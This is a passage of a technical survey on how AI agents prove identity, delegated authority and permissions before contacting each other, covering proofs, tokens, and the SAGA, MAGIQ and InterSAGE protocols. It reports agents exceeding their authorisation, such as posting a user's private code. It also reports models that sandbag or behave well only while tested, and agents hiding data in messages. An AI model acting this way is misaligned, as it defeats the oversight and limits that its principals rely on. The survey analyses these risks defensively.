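Lin and colleagues use such proofs in their system, Binding Agent ID. An agent's owner registers its identity on a blockchain. This identity is based on the owner's identifier, the agent's name, and hashes of the agent's program and configuration. Before working with another agent, the agent proves that its owner is present and that its configuration matches the registered one. It then adds a proof for every turn of the conversation. Each proof includes a check of the previous one, so nobody can drop or reorder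 a turn without breaking the chain of proofs.

| What the agent proves | Time to prove | Time to check | Size of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner's face matches | 15.0 s | 14 ms | 238 KB |
| The configuration matches | 31.4 s | 28 ms | 488 KB |
| First turn | 40.1 s | 43 ms | 737 KB |
| Second turn | 37.7 s | 74 ms | 987 KB |
| Third turn | 38.3 s | 93 ms | 1,236 KB |

On a computer with an Apple M1 chip, proving all five steps took 162 seconds, although running the program itself took less than a tenth of a second. That delay might be acceptable once, before a sensitive session, but not for every message of a long conversation. The receiving agent does much less work, since it only checks the latest proof.

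The proof covers the agent's program but not its language model, which runs on a provider's servers. Lin and colleagues add a proof that each response came from the named provider, but the provider could still substitute a different model. Zhou says Binding Agent ID proves the model's whole computation in about 120 seconds, which doesn't match Lin and colleagues' design. Zhou also makes a sounder criticism, that the program's hash stays the same when the agent acquires a tool while running.

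Proofs like these can also rest on bad inputs. The face check compares two lists of numbers, v₁ from the camera and v₂ from the agent's configuration file, and proves that they are similar enough:

(v₁ · v₂) / (‖v₁‖ ‖v₂‖) ≥ τ

The left side equals 1 when the two lists point in exactly the same direction, and τ is the threshold for a match. But the statement is also true if someone who has copied the configuration file enters the stored numbers for both lists, even if the owner is not in front of the camera.

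*Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (2026) treats this as a general problem. A range proof shows that the number an agent committed to lies within some range, but not where the number came from. An agent could make up a spending limit and still prove that it is under $10,000. The paper's solution is to combine the proof with hardware attestation. The attestation refers to the committed value and the proof contains a hash of the attestation, so an attacker can't replace either one separately. The receiver then knows that specific software read the value from its source, but must again trust the hardware maker.

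### Permission has a list, competence does not

Most of these methods help establish permissions. A complete list of permissions can exist because somebody granted each one and some system enforces it. If the gateway refuses every tool that isn't on the list, a receiver can learn what the agent may and may not do. Errors are possible, but an administrator can find them by inspecting the configuration.

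Testing is the main evidence of a language model's competence, since nobody can read that competence from the model's files in this way. A pass is much more informative than a failure. An agent that translates a laboratory report correctly has shown that it can. An agent that fails may lack the ability, but it may also have had poor instructions, lacked the right tool, or not tried.

The Attestable Audits experiment provides a good example, although it wasn't designed to study this question. The compressed Llama model scored 51.4% on the general knowledge test. Leaving out answers that the grading software couldn't interpret raised the score to 57.4%. The uncompressed model scored 58.9%, and Schnabl and colleagues cite 66.7% for Llama when the prompt includes five worked examples. Anyone who took 51.4% as the limit of the model's knowledge would have greatly underestimated it, because none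 of these changes added to what the model knew.

More testing helps only up to a point. Suppose an agent fails n tasks in a row, which an evaluator has drawn at random from some class of tasks. If its true success rate is p, the chance of that many failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 1% gives an upper limit on p with 99% confidence:

p ≤ 1 − 0.01^(1/n)

Zhou uses the same formula to put an upper limit on how often a substituted model could differ from the declared one. If an agent fails all 50 attempts, its success rate could still be almost 9%. If it fails all 500, the rate is at most 0.9%, but an agent with a 0.9% success rate will still succeed about nine times in 1,000 attempts.

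The formula also assumes that the agent tries as hard in the test as it would elsewhere, and testing it on more tasks can't ensure that it does. Schnabl and colleagues mention that models may deliberately underperform in evaluations. In 2026 both Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute reported that recent models often suspected they were being tested. A model that suspects a test may still do its best, but an evaluator who sees only a low score can't tell whether it did. An enclave doesn't help, because it would certify the low score as genuine either way.

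Test-awareness is much less of a problem when a model passes a test of skill. A model may fail to solve an equation on purpose, but if it solves one without having seen the answer beforehand, it has the skill. In a test of good conduct, a model that recognises the test can behave well just until the test ends. A certificate stating that an agent refused to forward patient records in 500 trials is therefore weaker evidence than one stating that it read 500 laboratory codes correctly.

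Test results also become outdated. An agent that gains a tool can usually still do what it could before, but its limits have to be tested again because it may now be able to do more. If its model changes, both its abilities and its limits have to be retested. A similar problem arises when a provider audits a compressed model and deploys the full one, as Attestable Audits allows. If the compressed model passes a skill test, the full one probably would too, but a failure by the compressed model is only weak evidence that the full one would fail.

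Contact with another agent can change what an agent is able to do, just as a new tool can. Testing Jones and colleagues' two models separately would have badly underestimated how many harmful coding tasks they could complete together.

### Rules that need a minimum and rules that need a maximum

Some contact rules require an agent to be able to do something, so they need a lower bound on its competence. Others are safe only if the agent can't do something, so they need an upper bound.

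| Contact rule | What it needs | Best available evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Only agents that read laboratory codes correctly may receive test orders | Minimum competence | A passed test, attested for the current model and tools |
| No connected pair may both read patient records and send data to the internet | Maximum permission | A complete tool list that a gateway enforces |
| Agents that can break into computers may not contact agents that control hospital equipment | Maximum competence | No adequate test for a capable general-purpose model |

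The laboratory rule is the easiest to support. One correct answer isn't enough, but the formula above also works for errors. Getting 50 codes out of 50 right puts the agent's error rate below about 9%, and getting 500 out of 500 right puts it below 1%. The agent has good reason to do its best, since it gains access by passing.

The equipment rule creates the opposite incentive, because a low score gets the agent admitted. Such a rule would usually work better if based on permissions. The hospital can't prove that an outside agent is unable to break into an infusion pump, but it can keep the pump's controls off any network the agent can reach and make sure that the agent in charge of the pump accepts only a few fixed commands.

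Rewriting doesn't work if the messages themselves are dangerous. An agent only needs to write well to persuade another agent or hide data in ordinary prose, so the only permission left to remove is permission to contact other agents. The cautious default is to assume that any capable language model writes well enough to do either, just as G assumes that an agent has every permission nobody has ruled out. This will block some harmless agents, perhaps many.

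A real upper bound is possible for agents that are simple by design. Suppose a weather agent contains a language model, but everything it sends goes through a small program that passes on only a temperature and a chance of rain, each as a whole number within a fixed range. The program then limits how much information each reply can carry, however capable the model is. The agent could still encode something in its choice of numbers, but only a few bits per reply. Hardware attestation or a zero-knowledge proof could show that this program is the one running, and if the program is the agent's only way to send anything, the receiver doesn't need to test the model.

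## How far can an agent's objectives be verified?

Most of the methods above would distinguish the insurer's agent from the patient's agent only by owner, even though their aims conflict. A contact rule that should treat them differently needs evidence about their objectives. "Objective" can mean four things, and signatures help verify some much more than others. The table uses an invented sub-agent, B, which the hospital's agent, H, sends to book a patient's blood test at the laboratory.

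| Meaning of "objective" | Example | What a signature can establish |
|---|---|---|
| The principal | B acts for the hospital | That the hospital authorised B |
| The assigned task | Book one blood test for one patient | That the hospital, through H, set this task |
| The declared purpose of a message | B asks for free times "to book a test" | That B gave this reason, but not that it is true |
| What B's behaviour in fact pursues | B may also be recording how busy the laboratory is | Nothing |

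A signed declaration of purpose is still useful. If the hospital later uses the laboratory's free times to negotiate prices, the laboratory can prove that B gave a different reason for asking. *A Trust and Authentication Framework for Cross-Domain Agent-to-Agent Communications* (King, Ramdhany and Liu, 2026), a draft posted with the IETF, also lets an issuer tie an access token to one task, so that an agent can't use it for unrelated work unless the policy allows that. Terms stating the permitted purpose can also be sent with an encrypted message, though somebody still has to enforce them.

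Declaring an agent's purpose can reveal private information. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes someone whose agent looks for a flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. The airline needs very little of this information. Flanagan also points out that a service can check an agent's authority without always knowing who granted it.

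### A signed grant from the principal

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose a way for a person to give an agent limited authority that strangers can check. It extends OAuth and a related login standard, OpenID Connect. If a ward manager wanted to authorise H, it would work like this:

1. The manager logs in to an identity provider, which issues a signed token saying who the manager is.
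2. The manager registers H with the provider. H has a token of its own, which can describe the system and its limitations.
3. The manager signs a third token, the delegation token. It contains references to the other two (such as their hashes), the limits of H's authority and an expiry time.
4. H presents the tokens to the laboratory, which checks the signatures, the references, the expiry time and whether H's request is within the limits.

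The references stop another agent from attaching the manager's grant to its own identity. H should also prove that it holds the matching private key, as King and colleagues require, because otherwise anyone who copied the tokens could use them.

With a delegation token, the laboratory also knows H's limits and can refuse a request that exceeds them. If the manager only stated those limits in H's prompt, the laboratory would never see them.

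Someone must write those limits precisely. South and colleagues distinguish limits on tasks, such as "draft a financial report", from limits on resources, such as read-only access to one folder. They recommend building on resource limits because ordinary software can enforce them. A language model can translate the manager's plain English into formal rules, which the manager then reviews. But the manager may overlook a mistake, or hostile text may trick the model into writing a rule that is too broad, and the signature on the grant would still be valid.

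### Passing on less authority

H now wants B to book the blood test. Under South and colleagues' proposal, H would describe the job and its limits to B in ordinary language. B would reply with a structured version, such as "create one appointment for patient 4172, no access to other records", and H or the manager would approve it. This leaves a good record, but the approver has to notice if B has asked for too much.

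A stricter approach builds the limit into the token. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed standard, requires that delegated permissions never exceed those of the agent that passes them on. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes two ways to do this. H can ask a central server to issue a narrower token for B. If the token uses a format such as Macaroons, H can instead narrow it without contacting anyone.

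Macaroons rely on a function F that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Suppose the laboratory's booking system has a secret key k and has issued H a token for managing the hospital's appointments. The token carries a tag, t₀, and H adds two restrictions, each of which produces a new tag:

t₀ = F(k, "hospital appointments")

t₁ = F(t₀, "one new booking, patient 4172")

t₂ = F(t₁, "expires at 5 p.m. today")

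H gives B the three texts and t₂, but keeps t₀ and t₁. When B presents the token, the booking system starts from k, recomputes the tags and checks that the last one matches t₂. B could add another restriction and pass the token on. It can't remove the expiry time, because that requires t₁, which B can't compute from t₂. The booking system must still remember that B has used the token, or B could book twice.

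This guarantees only that authority doesn't grow. If H names the wrong patient, B receives a valid token for the wrong patient. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes that the choice of scope may depend on a model, and that cryptography only prevents later steps from widening the scope.

According to *AI Identity* (2026), OAuth handles a single step of delegation well, but no protocol can prove which person authorised which agent to do what at the third or fourth step. The paper describes the proposals for narrowing authority along a delegation chain as not yet ready for production.

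### Mandates for agents that shop

Signed grants have come closest to everyday use in payments. Kaushik, the chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, describes how Google's Agent Payments Protocol puts the user's instructions into signed mandates, one for what to buy and one for how to pay. If the user won't be present at the checkout, the mandates are first "open", with conditions such as a budget and the permitted cards. Once the agent has chosen a purchase, they become "closed" and authorise a specific amount for one specific checkout. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent framework provides evidence of what the user approved, and can show the merchant and the card issuer only the parts each needs.

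A mandate for a holiday under $3,000 approves a budget but not every choice the agent makes, as PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) points out. An agent that always picked the hotel paying its developer the highest commission could stay within the budget, and every signature would be valid. The Legal Context Protocol records the terms an agent accepts and pauses riskier choices until a person approves them.

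The standards are still under development. Google and Mastercard have contributed their designs to the FIDO Alliance, where a working group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa is writing specifications. EMVCo, which manages the technical standards for chip cards, has released a draft framework for card payments by agents and asked for comments. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that the framework would let the parties to a payment see what the consumer authorised. Agents already make real purchases. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), FIDO's chief executive, Andrew Shikiar, describes live deployments but also hesitation whenever the stakes are high. FIDO writes such standards, so he has an interest in presenting them as the remedy.

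### How often agents exceed their task

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, measured how often agents do things their principals did not authorise, using 286 tasks based on 44 real cases. In one task, the user asked an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent found the right fix but also posted private code to the forum from the user's account, even though it could truthfully have declared its purpose as "fixing an error".

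The researchers ran every task with four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and runs it as an agent). The agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. Rates for individual combinations ranged from 10.5%, for GPT-5.6 Sol, to 26.6%, for GLM 5.3. More reasoning made almost no difference overall.

In matched pairs of tasks, agents exceeded their authority more often under ordinary pressures (23.5% of runs) than when someone had planted a malicious instruction (17.6%), so hostile instructions were not the main cause. Agents exceeded their authority in 14.0% of runs when they had consulted the user before finishing, compared with 21.6% when they had not. However, the agents chose when to ask, so asking may not have caused the difference.

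These figures probably overstate how often agents take unauthorised actions in everyday use, because the researchers built the tasks around situations where agents were known to have done so. They also left these actions technically possible, so the results describe agents without controls to block them. However, the figures may miss some violations, because the researchers counted only those they had listed in advance for each task.

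Some overstepping comes from vague instructions. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) notes that users rarely list what is off limits, so an agent has to infer it. An agent can also overstep by accessing information rather than taking an action, even when its motive looks helpful. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) gives the example of an agent that helps with a travel budget by reading someone's bank activity without permission.

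### Admission by alignment test or reputation

If declarations can't show what an agent will do, a network could instead admit agents that pass an alignment assessment, which tests whether they act as their principals intend. Zhang and colleagues found that the average rate of overstepping ranged from 15.4% for the best model to 23.7% for the worst, which suggests that such tests can distinguish better-aligned models from worse ones. A hospital could reasonably prefer the model with the lowest rate.

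But a result for a model doesn't necessarily hold for an agent built on it. GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its authority in 13.5% of runs in OpenAI's harness and 18.9% in Anthropic's. Testing only for harmful outcomes would also miss many violations, since 36.6% of them occurred in tasks where overstepping caused no direct harm to safety or privacy. A model that recognises a test of conduct may behave better during it, as explained in the previous section. And an assessment of H doesn't constrain B, a gap that *AI Identity* identifies in current schemes for vetting agents.

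Reputation has the advantage of reflecting real behaviour, but a short record is weak evidence. An agent that oversteps on 10.5% of tasks still has about a one-in-three chance of a clean record after ten tasks, if the tasks are independent (0.895¹⁰ ≈ 0.33). Partners can also rate only what they notice. The laboratory would see that B booked the test correctly, but not that B had kept a copy of the laboratory's schedule.

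Reputation also works badly against an operator willing to wait. Suppose an operator earns $1 from each honest booking and could make $5,000 by stealing data once. After 1,000 honest bookings it has an excellent record, but the theft is still profitable unless getting caught would cost it more than $5,000 in future business. The operator would lose less if it could start again with a clean record just by using a new domain name. Tying the reputation to a verified owner helps, but the owner could still decide that the theft is worth it.

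Test results and reputation are therefore reasonable extra conditions for admitting an agent and could help decide how much authority it receives, but they are poor substitutes for limits on that authority.

### Limiting harm without knowing motives

South and colleagues argue that limiting which resources an agent can reach protects people even if the model is misaligned or somebody has tricked it. If the programming agent had been able to read the forum but not use the account, it could not have posted there. Whatever B's motives are, its token lets it make only one booking.

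This is the best reason not to make contact depend on verified motives, but it has limits. B can still choose a bad time, or encode a little information in its choice. An agent that needs permission to send email can also use that permission to send the wrong email. Restrictions also work only where someone enforces them, and South and colleagues acknowledge that enforcement often relies on the other party's systems.

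### One agent, two rival laboratories

A rule can reduce some dangers, such as conflicts of interest, without judging anyone's motives. The Brewer–Nash model, also called the Chinese Wall, comes from finance, where a consultant who has seen one bank's secrets should not advise its competitor. The model groups competing companies into conflict classes. A consultant may start with any company's files, but after reading them may not read those of any other company in the same class.

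Let y(o) be the company that file o belongs to, x(o) its conflict class, and N the set of files an agent has already read. The agent may read o if this holds for every file o′ in N:

y(o) = y(o′) or x(o) ≠ x(o′)

In other words, each earlier file must come either from the same company or from a different conflict class. Public information is exempt.

Suppose two rival laboratories, Northside and Southside, both want the same pricing agent to help them bid for the hospital's contract. The agent may accept either. Once it has read Northside's costs, the rule blocks it from reading Southside's files but still lets it read the hospital's files. For agents, the rule must also cover messages, because Southside's agent could send the pricing agent Southside's costs in a message.

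The model also restricts writing. Roughly, an agent that has read one company's secrets may not write to another company's files. Otherwise, the pricing agent could put Northside's costs into a hospital file, where an agent working for Southside could read them.

Brewer–Nash differs from the contact rules discussed so far because whether an agent may make contact depends on what it has already read. The enforcement point must keep that history itself, since an agent could leave things out of its own account. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes a similar system, Bounded Agents, which records a session's history and rejects prohibited combinations of actions. *enclawed* (2026), a security framework for AI assistants, treats Brewer–Nash as a layer that can be added to its main controls.

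An operator can start a fresh copy of the pricing agent with an empty memory, whereas a human consultant can't forget Northside's costs. Whether the new copy may work for Southside depends on whether the work history belongs to the software or to each running copy. Flanagan reports that participants at a 2026 IETF meeting discussed a similar ambiguity over whether identity refers to a piece of software or one running copy. If the history belongs to the software, a single job for Northside would bar a popular product from serving any of Northside's rivals. If it belongs to the running copy, Southside can use another copy, but this is safe only if the two share no memory, logs or later training data. The operator may still be able to read both copies' files, so the laboratories would need a separate rule for the operator's staff and its other agents.

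## How is the rule applied when two agents first make contact?

After one agent finds another, an enforcement point checks the evidence of each agent's attributes and whom it acts for against the contact rule, then decides whether the two may communicate. If they may, they agree on keys and limits. In the Agent2Agent protocol, whoever runs the receiving agent makes most of the decision. In two research systems, SAGA and MAGIQ, a central service makes it. A third proposal, InterSAGE, can leave it to protected software that runs alongside each agent.

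### What Agent2Agent requires

According to the Agentic AI Foundation, Agent2Agent standardises Agent Cards, tasks, messages and artifacts (the results of tasks). If the hospital's agent H wanted to contact the laboratory's agent L, it would read L's card to find out which kinds of credential L accepts, then attach one to every request. The protocol does not cover how H obtains the credential, according to Google's 2025 documentation.

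L's server must authenticate every request. Version 1.0 also requires it to check that the caller is authorised for each operation, as AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) explains. For example, a caller that asks for a list of tasks should receive only the tasks it is allowed to see.

The A2A protocol leaves each server to decide which callers to authorise because, according to *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, only the server knows which skills, data and actions each caller may use. One laboratory could therefore demand a health-data certificate while another accepted anyone with a valid key, and both would comply with the protocol. NVIDIA's *Agent-to-Agent (A2A) Authentication for NeMo Agent Toolkit* describes one way to authorise callers, using OAuth tokens that carry narrow permissions, such as running one calculator agent. Because these tokens only limit what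 a caller may request, they don't restrict how it uses the response.

In the general formula's terms, version 1.0 requires L to have some version of P_r, its own demands on the sender. H can read L's card and decide not to make contact, which amounts to P_s. But nobody in the exchange is responsible for G, the system-wide rule about the pair.

The Agent Capability Negotiation and Binding Protocol, a 2025 proposal that builds on Agent Name Service, takes agents through ten steps, from searching for a suitable partner to a signed commitment about the work. This could help H find a laboratory that offers a certain test and settle the terms. However, the protocol mainly addresses a different problem, because negotiating is already communication and a contact rule would have to apply before it starts.

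### SAGA: a provider that hands out keys

*SAGA* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built around a central service called the Provider. People register with the Provider under a verified identity and then register their agents. For each agent, the owner creates a certificate for encrypted connections, a long-term access key and a batch of one-time keys. The owner signs and uploads the public halves of these keys, while the agent keeps the private halves.

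The owner also gives the Provider a contact policy, which limits who may contact the agent and how many one-time keys each caller may have. In the paper's example, Alice's calendar agent may have 15 keys, other calendar agents at her company 10, and any other agent at the company 25. If several rules match a caller, the most specific one applies. A caller that matches no rule gets no key.

If H wanted to contact L, it would work like this:

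1. H asks the Provider for L.
2. The Provider checks that L's policy allows H and that H has keys left. It sends H one of L's one-time keys with L's address and certificates, and reduces H's remaining number by one.
3. H checks the signatures, opens an encrypted connection to L and presents the one-time key. It also shows the Provider's signature on its own registration.
4. H and L each compute the same secret, which nobody else can compute.
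5. L creates a token with an expiry time and a maximum number of requests, encrypts it with the secret and sends it to H.
6. H attaches the token to each request. When the token runs out, H has to return to the Provider for another key.

Step 4 uses Diffie–Hellman key exchange. Let a be H's private access key and b the private half of L's one-time key. The public halves are gᵃ and gᵇ, computed modulo a large prime p, and both agents can reach the same value:

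(gᵇ)ᵃ = (gᵃ)ᵇ = gᵃᵇ mod p

H computes the left side and L computes the middle. An eavesdropper who sees only gᵃ and gᵇ has no practical way to find gᵃᵇ with an ordinary computer.

The Provider takes no part in the conversation after step 2, so it never sees the messages, but it still controls the total number of requests. If H may have 15 keys and each token allows ten requests, H can make 150 requests before L's owner has to approve more. Allowing more requests per token means agents contact the Provider less often, but it also gives a hijacked agent more time to do damage.

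In SAGA, only the receiver's owner sets a policy, so the Provider would check whether the laboratory accepts H, but not whether the hospital wants H to contact the laboratory.

Syros and colleagues assume that the Provider follows the protocol but may try to learn from what it sees. They also assume that agents may be malicious and may steal each other's tokens, copy themselves or share their keys. Seven of the eight attacks they tried failed. For example, L rejected an expired token and a token issued to a different agent, and the Provider refused a caller that the policy didn't allow. In the eighth, a malicious agent had a valid token, so it could communicate until the token ran out.

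A copy of an agent gets the original's access if it has the original's keys. SAGA therefore verifies that the caller holds certain keys, but not which model or tools it is using.

SAGA delayed each task by 0.165 seconds when the agents were in Asia and Europe, the Provider was in the western United States and there were ten requests per token. The tasks took between 28 seconds and six minutes, mostly because of the language models, so the delay added less than 0.6%.

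### MAGIQ: two policies and a countdown

*MAGIQ* (Avizheh, Mallick and colleagues, 2026) keeps the central Provider but has it check both agents' policies. Owners can also limit the number of sessions, the number of messages in each session and the time an agent may spend on it.

The other main change is protection against quantum computers. A large enough quantum computer could break the Diffie–Hellman exchange and the signatures in SAGA. Draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology would deprecate such methods by 2030 and retire them by 2035. MAGIQ's signatures instead rely on hash functions, which quantum computers weaken much less, and its connections use a post-quantum version of TLS.

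Hash functions also let the agents count messages in a way that a dishonest partner can't cheat. An agent with a budget of n messages starts from a secret value x₀ and applies a hash function F repeatedly:

x₁ = F(x₀), x₂ = F(x₁), …, xₙ = F(xₙ₋₁)

The agent's owner's software signs the last value, xₙ, and the number n. With its first message, the agent reveals xₙ₋₁, and the receiver checks that F(xₙ₋₁) = xₙ. The next message reveals xₙ₋₂, and so on. Nobody can run F backwards, so only the agent that made the chain knows the next value. Once it has revealed x₀, it has no values left to reveal.

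The real chain also mixes the session's identifier and the other agent's name into each step, so an agent can't reuse the values in another session. The agent could make a new chain, but it would need another signature from its owner's software. MAGIQ assumes that trusted hardware protects that software. If the agent could make the software sign anything, the countdown would no longer limit the agent.

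Time limits are weaker because they depend on the agents' clocks. MAGIQ guarantees only the honest agent's time limit when one agent is dishonest, and neither limit when both are.

### Two requests through MAGIQ

Suppose the hospital and the laboratory have listed each other's agents, and H may open five sessions with L. In each session, H may send 20 messages over 30 minutes, and L may send 10 over 15 minutes. The numbers are invented, but the steps come from MAGIQ.

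1. H sends the Provider its own name and L's. The Provider finds each agent in the other's policy and sees that five sessions remain. It reduces the counter to four and gives H the laboratory agent's address, its keys and a signed permission that names both agents.
2. H picks a random value, r₁, and makes a chain for its 20 messages, which the hospital's software signs. It sends L the random value, the signed chain, its limits and the Provider's permission.
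3. L checks the signatures and picks its own random value, r₂. It makes a chain for 10 messages, which the laboratory's software signs, and computes the session key F(r₁, r₂). L's reply contains r₂, its limits and a tag computed with the session key.
4. H computes the same key and checks the tag and the laboratory's signature. It can then send its first request, with the next value from its chain and a tag of its own.

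The tags show that nobody outside the session has altered or reordered the messages, and TLS keeps the messages secret. TLS also protects the session key by hiding r₁ and r₂, since anyone who saw both could compute the key.

The handshake uses one message from each budget, so L can reply nine more times. The session ends after L's last reply or after 15 minutes, whichever comes first, even though H still has messages left.

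Now the advertising broker's agent, A, asks to contact H. The hospital's policy doesn't list A, so the Provider gives A neither H's address nor a permission. If A already knows the address and contacts H directly, H rejects the contact because A has no permission. A can't use another agent's permission either, since the Provider's signature covers the caller's name and key.

The decisions match those in the original example, but the reasons differ. A was refused only because the hospital hadn't listed it, not because it lacked a certificate or had internet access. If the broker persuaded a hospital administrator to add its agent, the Provider would allow the contact. The laboratory can't configure MAGIQ to accept every agent with a verified owner, as L's policy did before, so it has to list H by name in advance.

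### How well MAGIQ is proven, and what it costs

Avizheh and colleagues prove MAGIQ secure by comparing it with a hypothetical system in which a fully trusted party enforces every policy. They show that no realistic attacker could tell the two systems apart, even with a quantum computer, control of the network and a group of corrupted agents sharing their secrets. This proof is much stronger evidence of security than a list of failed attacks.

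The proof assumes that the hash functions behave as ideal random functions, that the attacker chooses which agents to corrupt before the protocol starts, and that the Provider and the agents' owners are honest.

| | SAGA | MAGIQ |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's computation to register an agent, once | 15 ms | 36 s |
| Provider's computation per contact request | 1.46 ms | 2.96 ms |
| Data sent to set up a session | 2.12 KB | 88.65 KB |
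| Data sent per request | 0.59 KB | 0.56 KB |
| Delay added to a task | 0.165 s | 0.176 s |

Registration takes much longer in MAGIQ because the owner's computer must prepare a large set of signing keys. After that, the additional delay is barely noticeable. At 2.96 milliseconds per request, one processor handling requests one at a time could answer about 338 per second, excluding network and database delays.

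The amount of data is a bigger drawback. Most of the 88.65 KB is post-quantum certificates and signatures, which make up about 94% of the traffic in a session of ten requests. This would hardly matter for a hospital, but it might for a network of small sensors that exchange one reading per session.

### InterSAGE: deciding on attributes

Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *InterSAGE*, propose a system that can evaluate a stranger's attributes. It has four layers:

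| Layer | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Identity | A card signed by a registry, with the agent's identifier, public key and maximum permissions |
| Discovery | A signed credential for each skill and tool the agent advertises |
| Trust negotiation | A check of both agents, which produces tokens for one session |
| Accountability | A signed record of what each agent did |

The identity card also ties an agent to its developer, code, operator and place of deployment. Each agent relies on a kernel, which here means protected software that holds the agent's private key and signs for it. The language model never has the key, so hostile text can't make the model reveal it.

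Before contacting L, H checks the credentials that L advertises. Each credential must be current, name L, and have a valid signature from its issuer. L's identity card must also allow every permission the skill or tool needs. The two kernels then verify both identity cards with the registry and exchange signed random numbers. Finally, L can use its policy to evaluate H's attributes, such as its developer, its operator, how thoroughly its identity was verified, and its risk level.

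The session's permissions are those that all three sources allow:

S_session = S_policy ∩ S_H ∩ S_L

S_H and S_L are the maximum permissions on the two identity cards, and S_policy is the permissions L's policy grants. The ∩ keeps only the permissions that appear in all three sets, so a badly written policy can't give a session more permissions than the two cards have in common.

This differs from G, which depends on the two agents' combined permissions. In the original example, H can read patient records and L can run code. They have no permission in common, so the session would grant nothing unless both cards also listed another permission, such as exchanging messages. For H and A, the intersection would leave out internet access, but A would keep that permission outside the session. If H had told A about a patient, A could later send the information over the internet. InterSAGE would need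 a separate test to enforce G.

The published handshake also seems to have two problems. First, each kernel signs a random number it chose itself. Normally each side signs a number chosen by the other, which proves that it is answering now. An attacker who had recorded L's number and signature could replay them to H, and the signature would still be valid. Second, Zou and colleagues say the numbers work once and expire after 60 seconds, but H can't tell from the number alone when L created it.

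The other problem is that the kernels compute the shared secret by hashing the two numbers and the two signatures, so anyone who sees those four values can compute it too. The exchange therefore needs to run over an encrypted connection. Both problems look easy to fix. For example, each kernel could sign both numbers and both agents' names, and the protocol could add a proper key exchange.

InterSAGE assumes an honest registry and uncorrupted kernels, but allows for an attacker who controls the network and an agent's language model. Zou and colleagues say they prove its security properties, but they give only informal arguments and leave detailed proofs and performance tests to later papers. They also rate InterSAGE above seven other systems on 13 criteria. Most of those criteria correspond to InterSAGE's own layers, so its high rating is not very surprising.

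### What a list of names would need to enforce G

| Design | Whose policy applies | What the policy examines |
|---|---|---|
| Agent2Agent 1.0 | Receiver's | Whatever the implementer chooses |
| SAGA | Receiver's | Agents' names, with wildcards |
| MAGIQ | Both agents' | Named peers |
| InterSAGE | Receiver's, within the limits on both identity cards | Attributes |

SAGA's wildcards let a rule select agents partly by their attributes. For example, a rule can admit every agent at a certain company whose name ends in "email_agent". The company is a real attribute of the agent, but owners choose the last part of the name, so an employee could call any agent "email_agent", whatever it does.

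A system based on names could still enforce G if the Provider performed one more check. With C_s and C_r as the sender's and receiver's lists of permitted peers and k as the number of sessions they have left, the test would become:

allow(s, r, c) = (r ∈ C_s) ∧ (s ∈ C_r) ∧ (k > 0) ∧ G(a_s, a_r, c)

MAGIQ already performs the first three checks. For the fourth, the Provider would need both agents' attributes from sources it trusts.

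Another option is to evaluate G in advance and remove forbidden pairs from the lists. The Provider could then stay as it is. But if one agent in a network of a thousand gained a tool, somebody would have to notice and re-evaluate 999 pairs. If G also depended on a security alert, the alert could change every list at once. Checking G at each request seems better, because the Provider needs only the current attributes of two agents.

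The stricter version of G, which covers connected groups, also needs a history of sessions. The Provider sees every new session it authorises, so it could record that H has talked to L and later refuse A's request to talk to L. It would have to keep the record after the first session ended, because L might still remember what H said.

### A central provider, a gateway or a direct check

A gateway is a server that an organisation places in front of its agents, so that their incoming and outgoing messages pass through it. The two agents can also check each other directly. Each arrangement has different weaknesses.

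| | Central provider | Gateway | Direct check |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it learns | Who asks to contact whom, and when | The same for its own agents, and the messages if it decrypts them | Each agent learns what the other discloses |
| If it stops working | No new sessions, but current ones can continue | All traffic through it stops | Only that agent's contacts stop |
| If an attacker controls it | It can approve forbidden contacts anywhere in the system | It can let anything through to one organisation's agents | The other agent's check still works |
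| Sessions it can count | All those it authorises | Those that pass through it | The agent's own |

The central provider is the most useful place to apply a system-wide rule, but its compromise would also do the most damage. *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) reports 16 attacks carried out on SAGA from inside a compromised Provider. Four allowed forbidden contacts and five blocked permitted ones. Others let people in without checking their identity, exposed private data or secretly ignored an owner's request to deactivate an agent.

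Laws and colleagues tested three main defences. In the strongest, several copies of the Provider's database have to agree on each change, and 3f + 1 copies can tolerate f that behave maliciously. This reduced throughput to about 1% of SAGA's for the most common requests. It also raised the delay from 0.32 to 2.45 seconds in a test with the agents and the Provider on different continents. The longer delay may be acceptable for a hospital, since the language models in the same test took between 8 and 34 seconds. However, the defence doesn't stop a compromised copy from leaking data.

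The second defence is auditing, which kept about 85% of the throughput. An auditor registers test agents and checks, for example, whether the Provider lets two of them communicate when their policies forbid it. If the Provider cheats on each check with probability α, and the auditor runs m reliable checks every δ seconds, the average time to detection is:

δ / (1 − (1 − α)ᵐ)

With three checks every 15 seconds, it takes about 23 seconds on average to catch a Provider that cheats 30% of the time, and more than eight minutes to catch one that cheats 1% of the time.

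The formula assumes that the Provider treats the auditor like everyone else, and Laws and colleagues' simulated attacker targeted all users alike. A real attacker might want only to connect A to H. The Provider could then answer every other request correctly, and the audits would never find anything. The hospital could have a test agent try to contact H, but that test would miss an exception made only for A.

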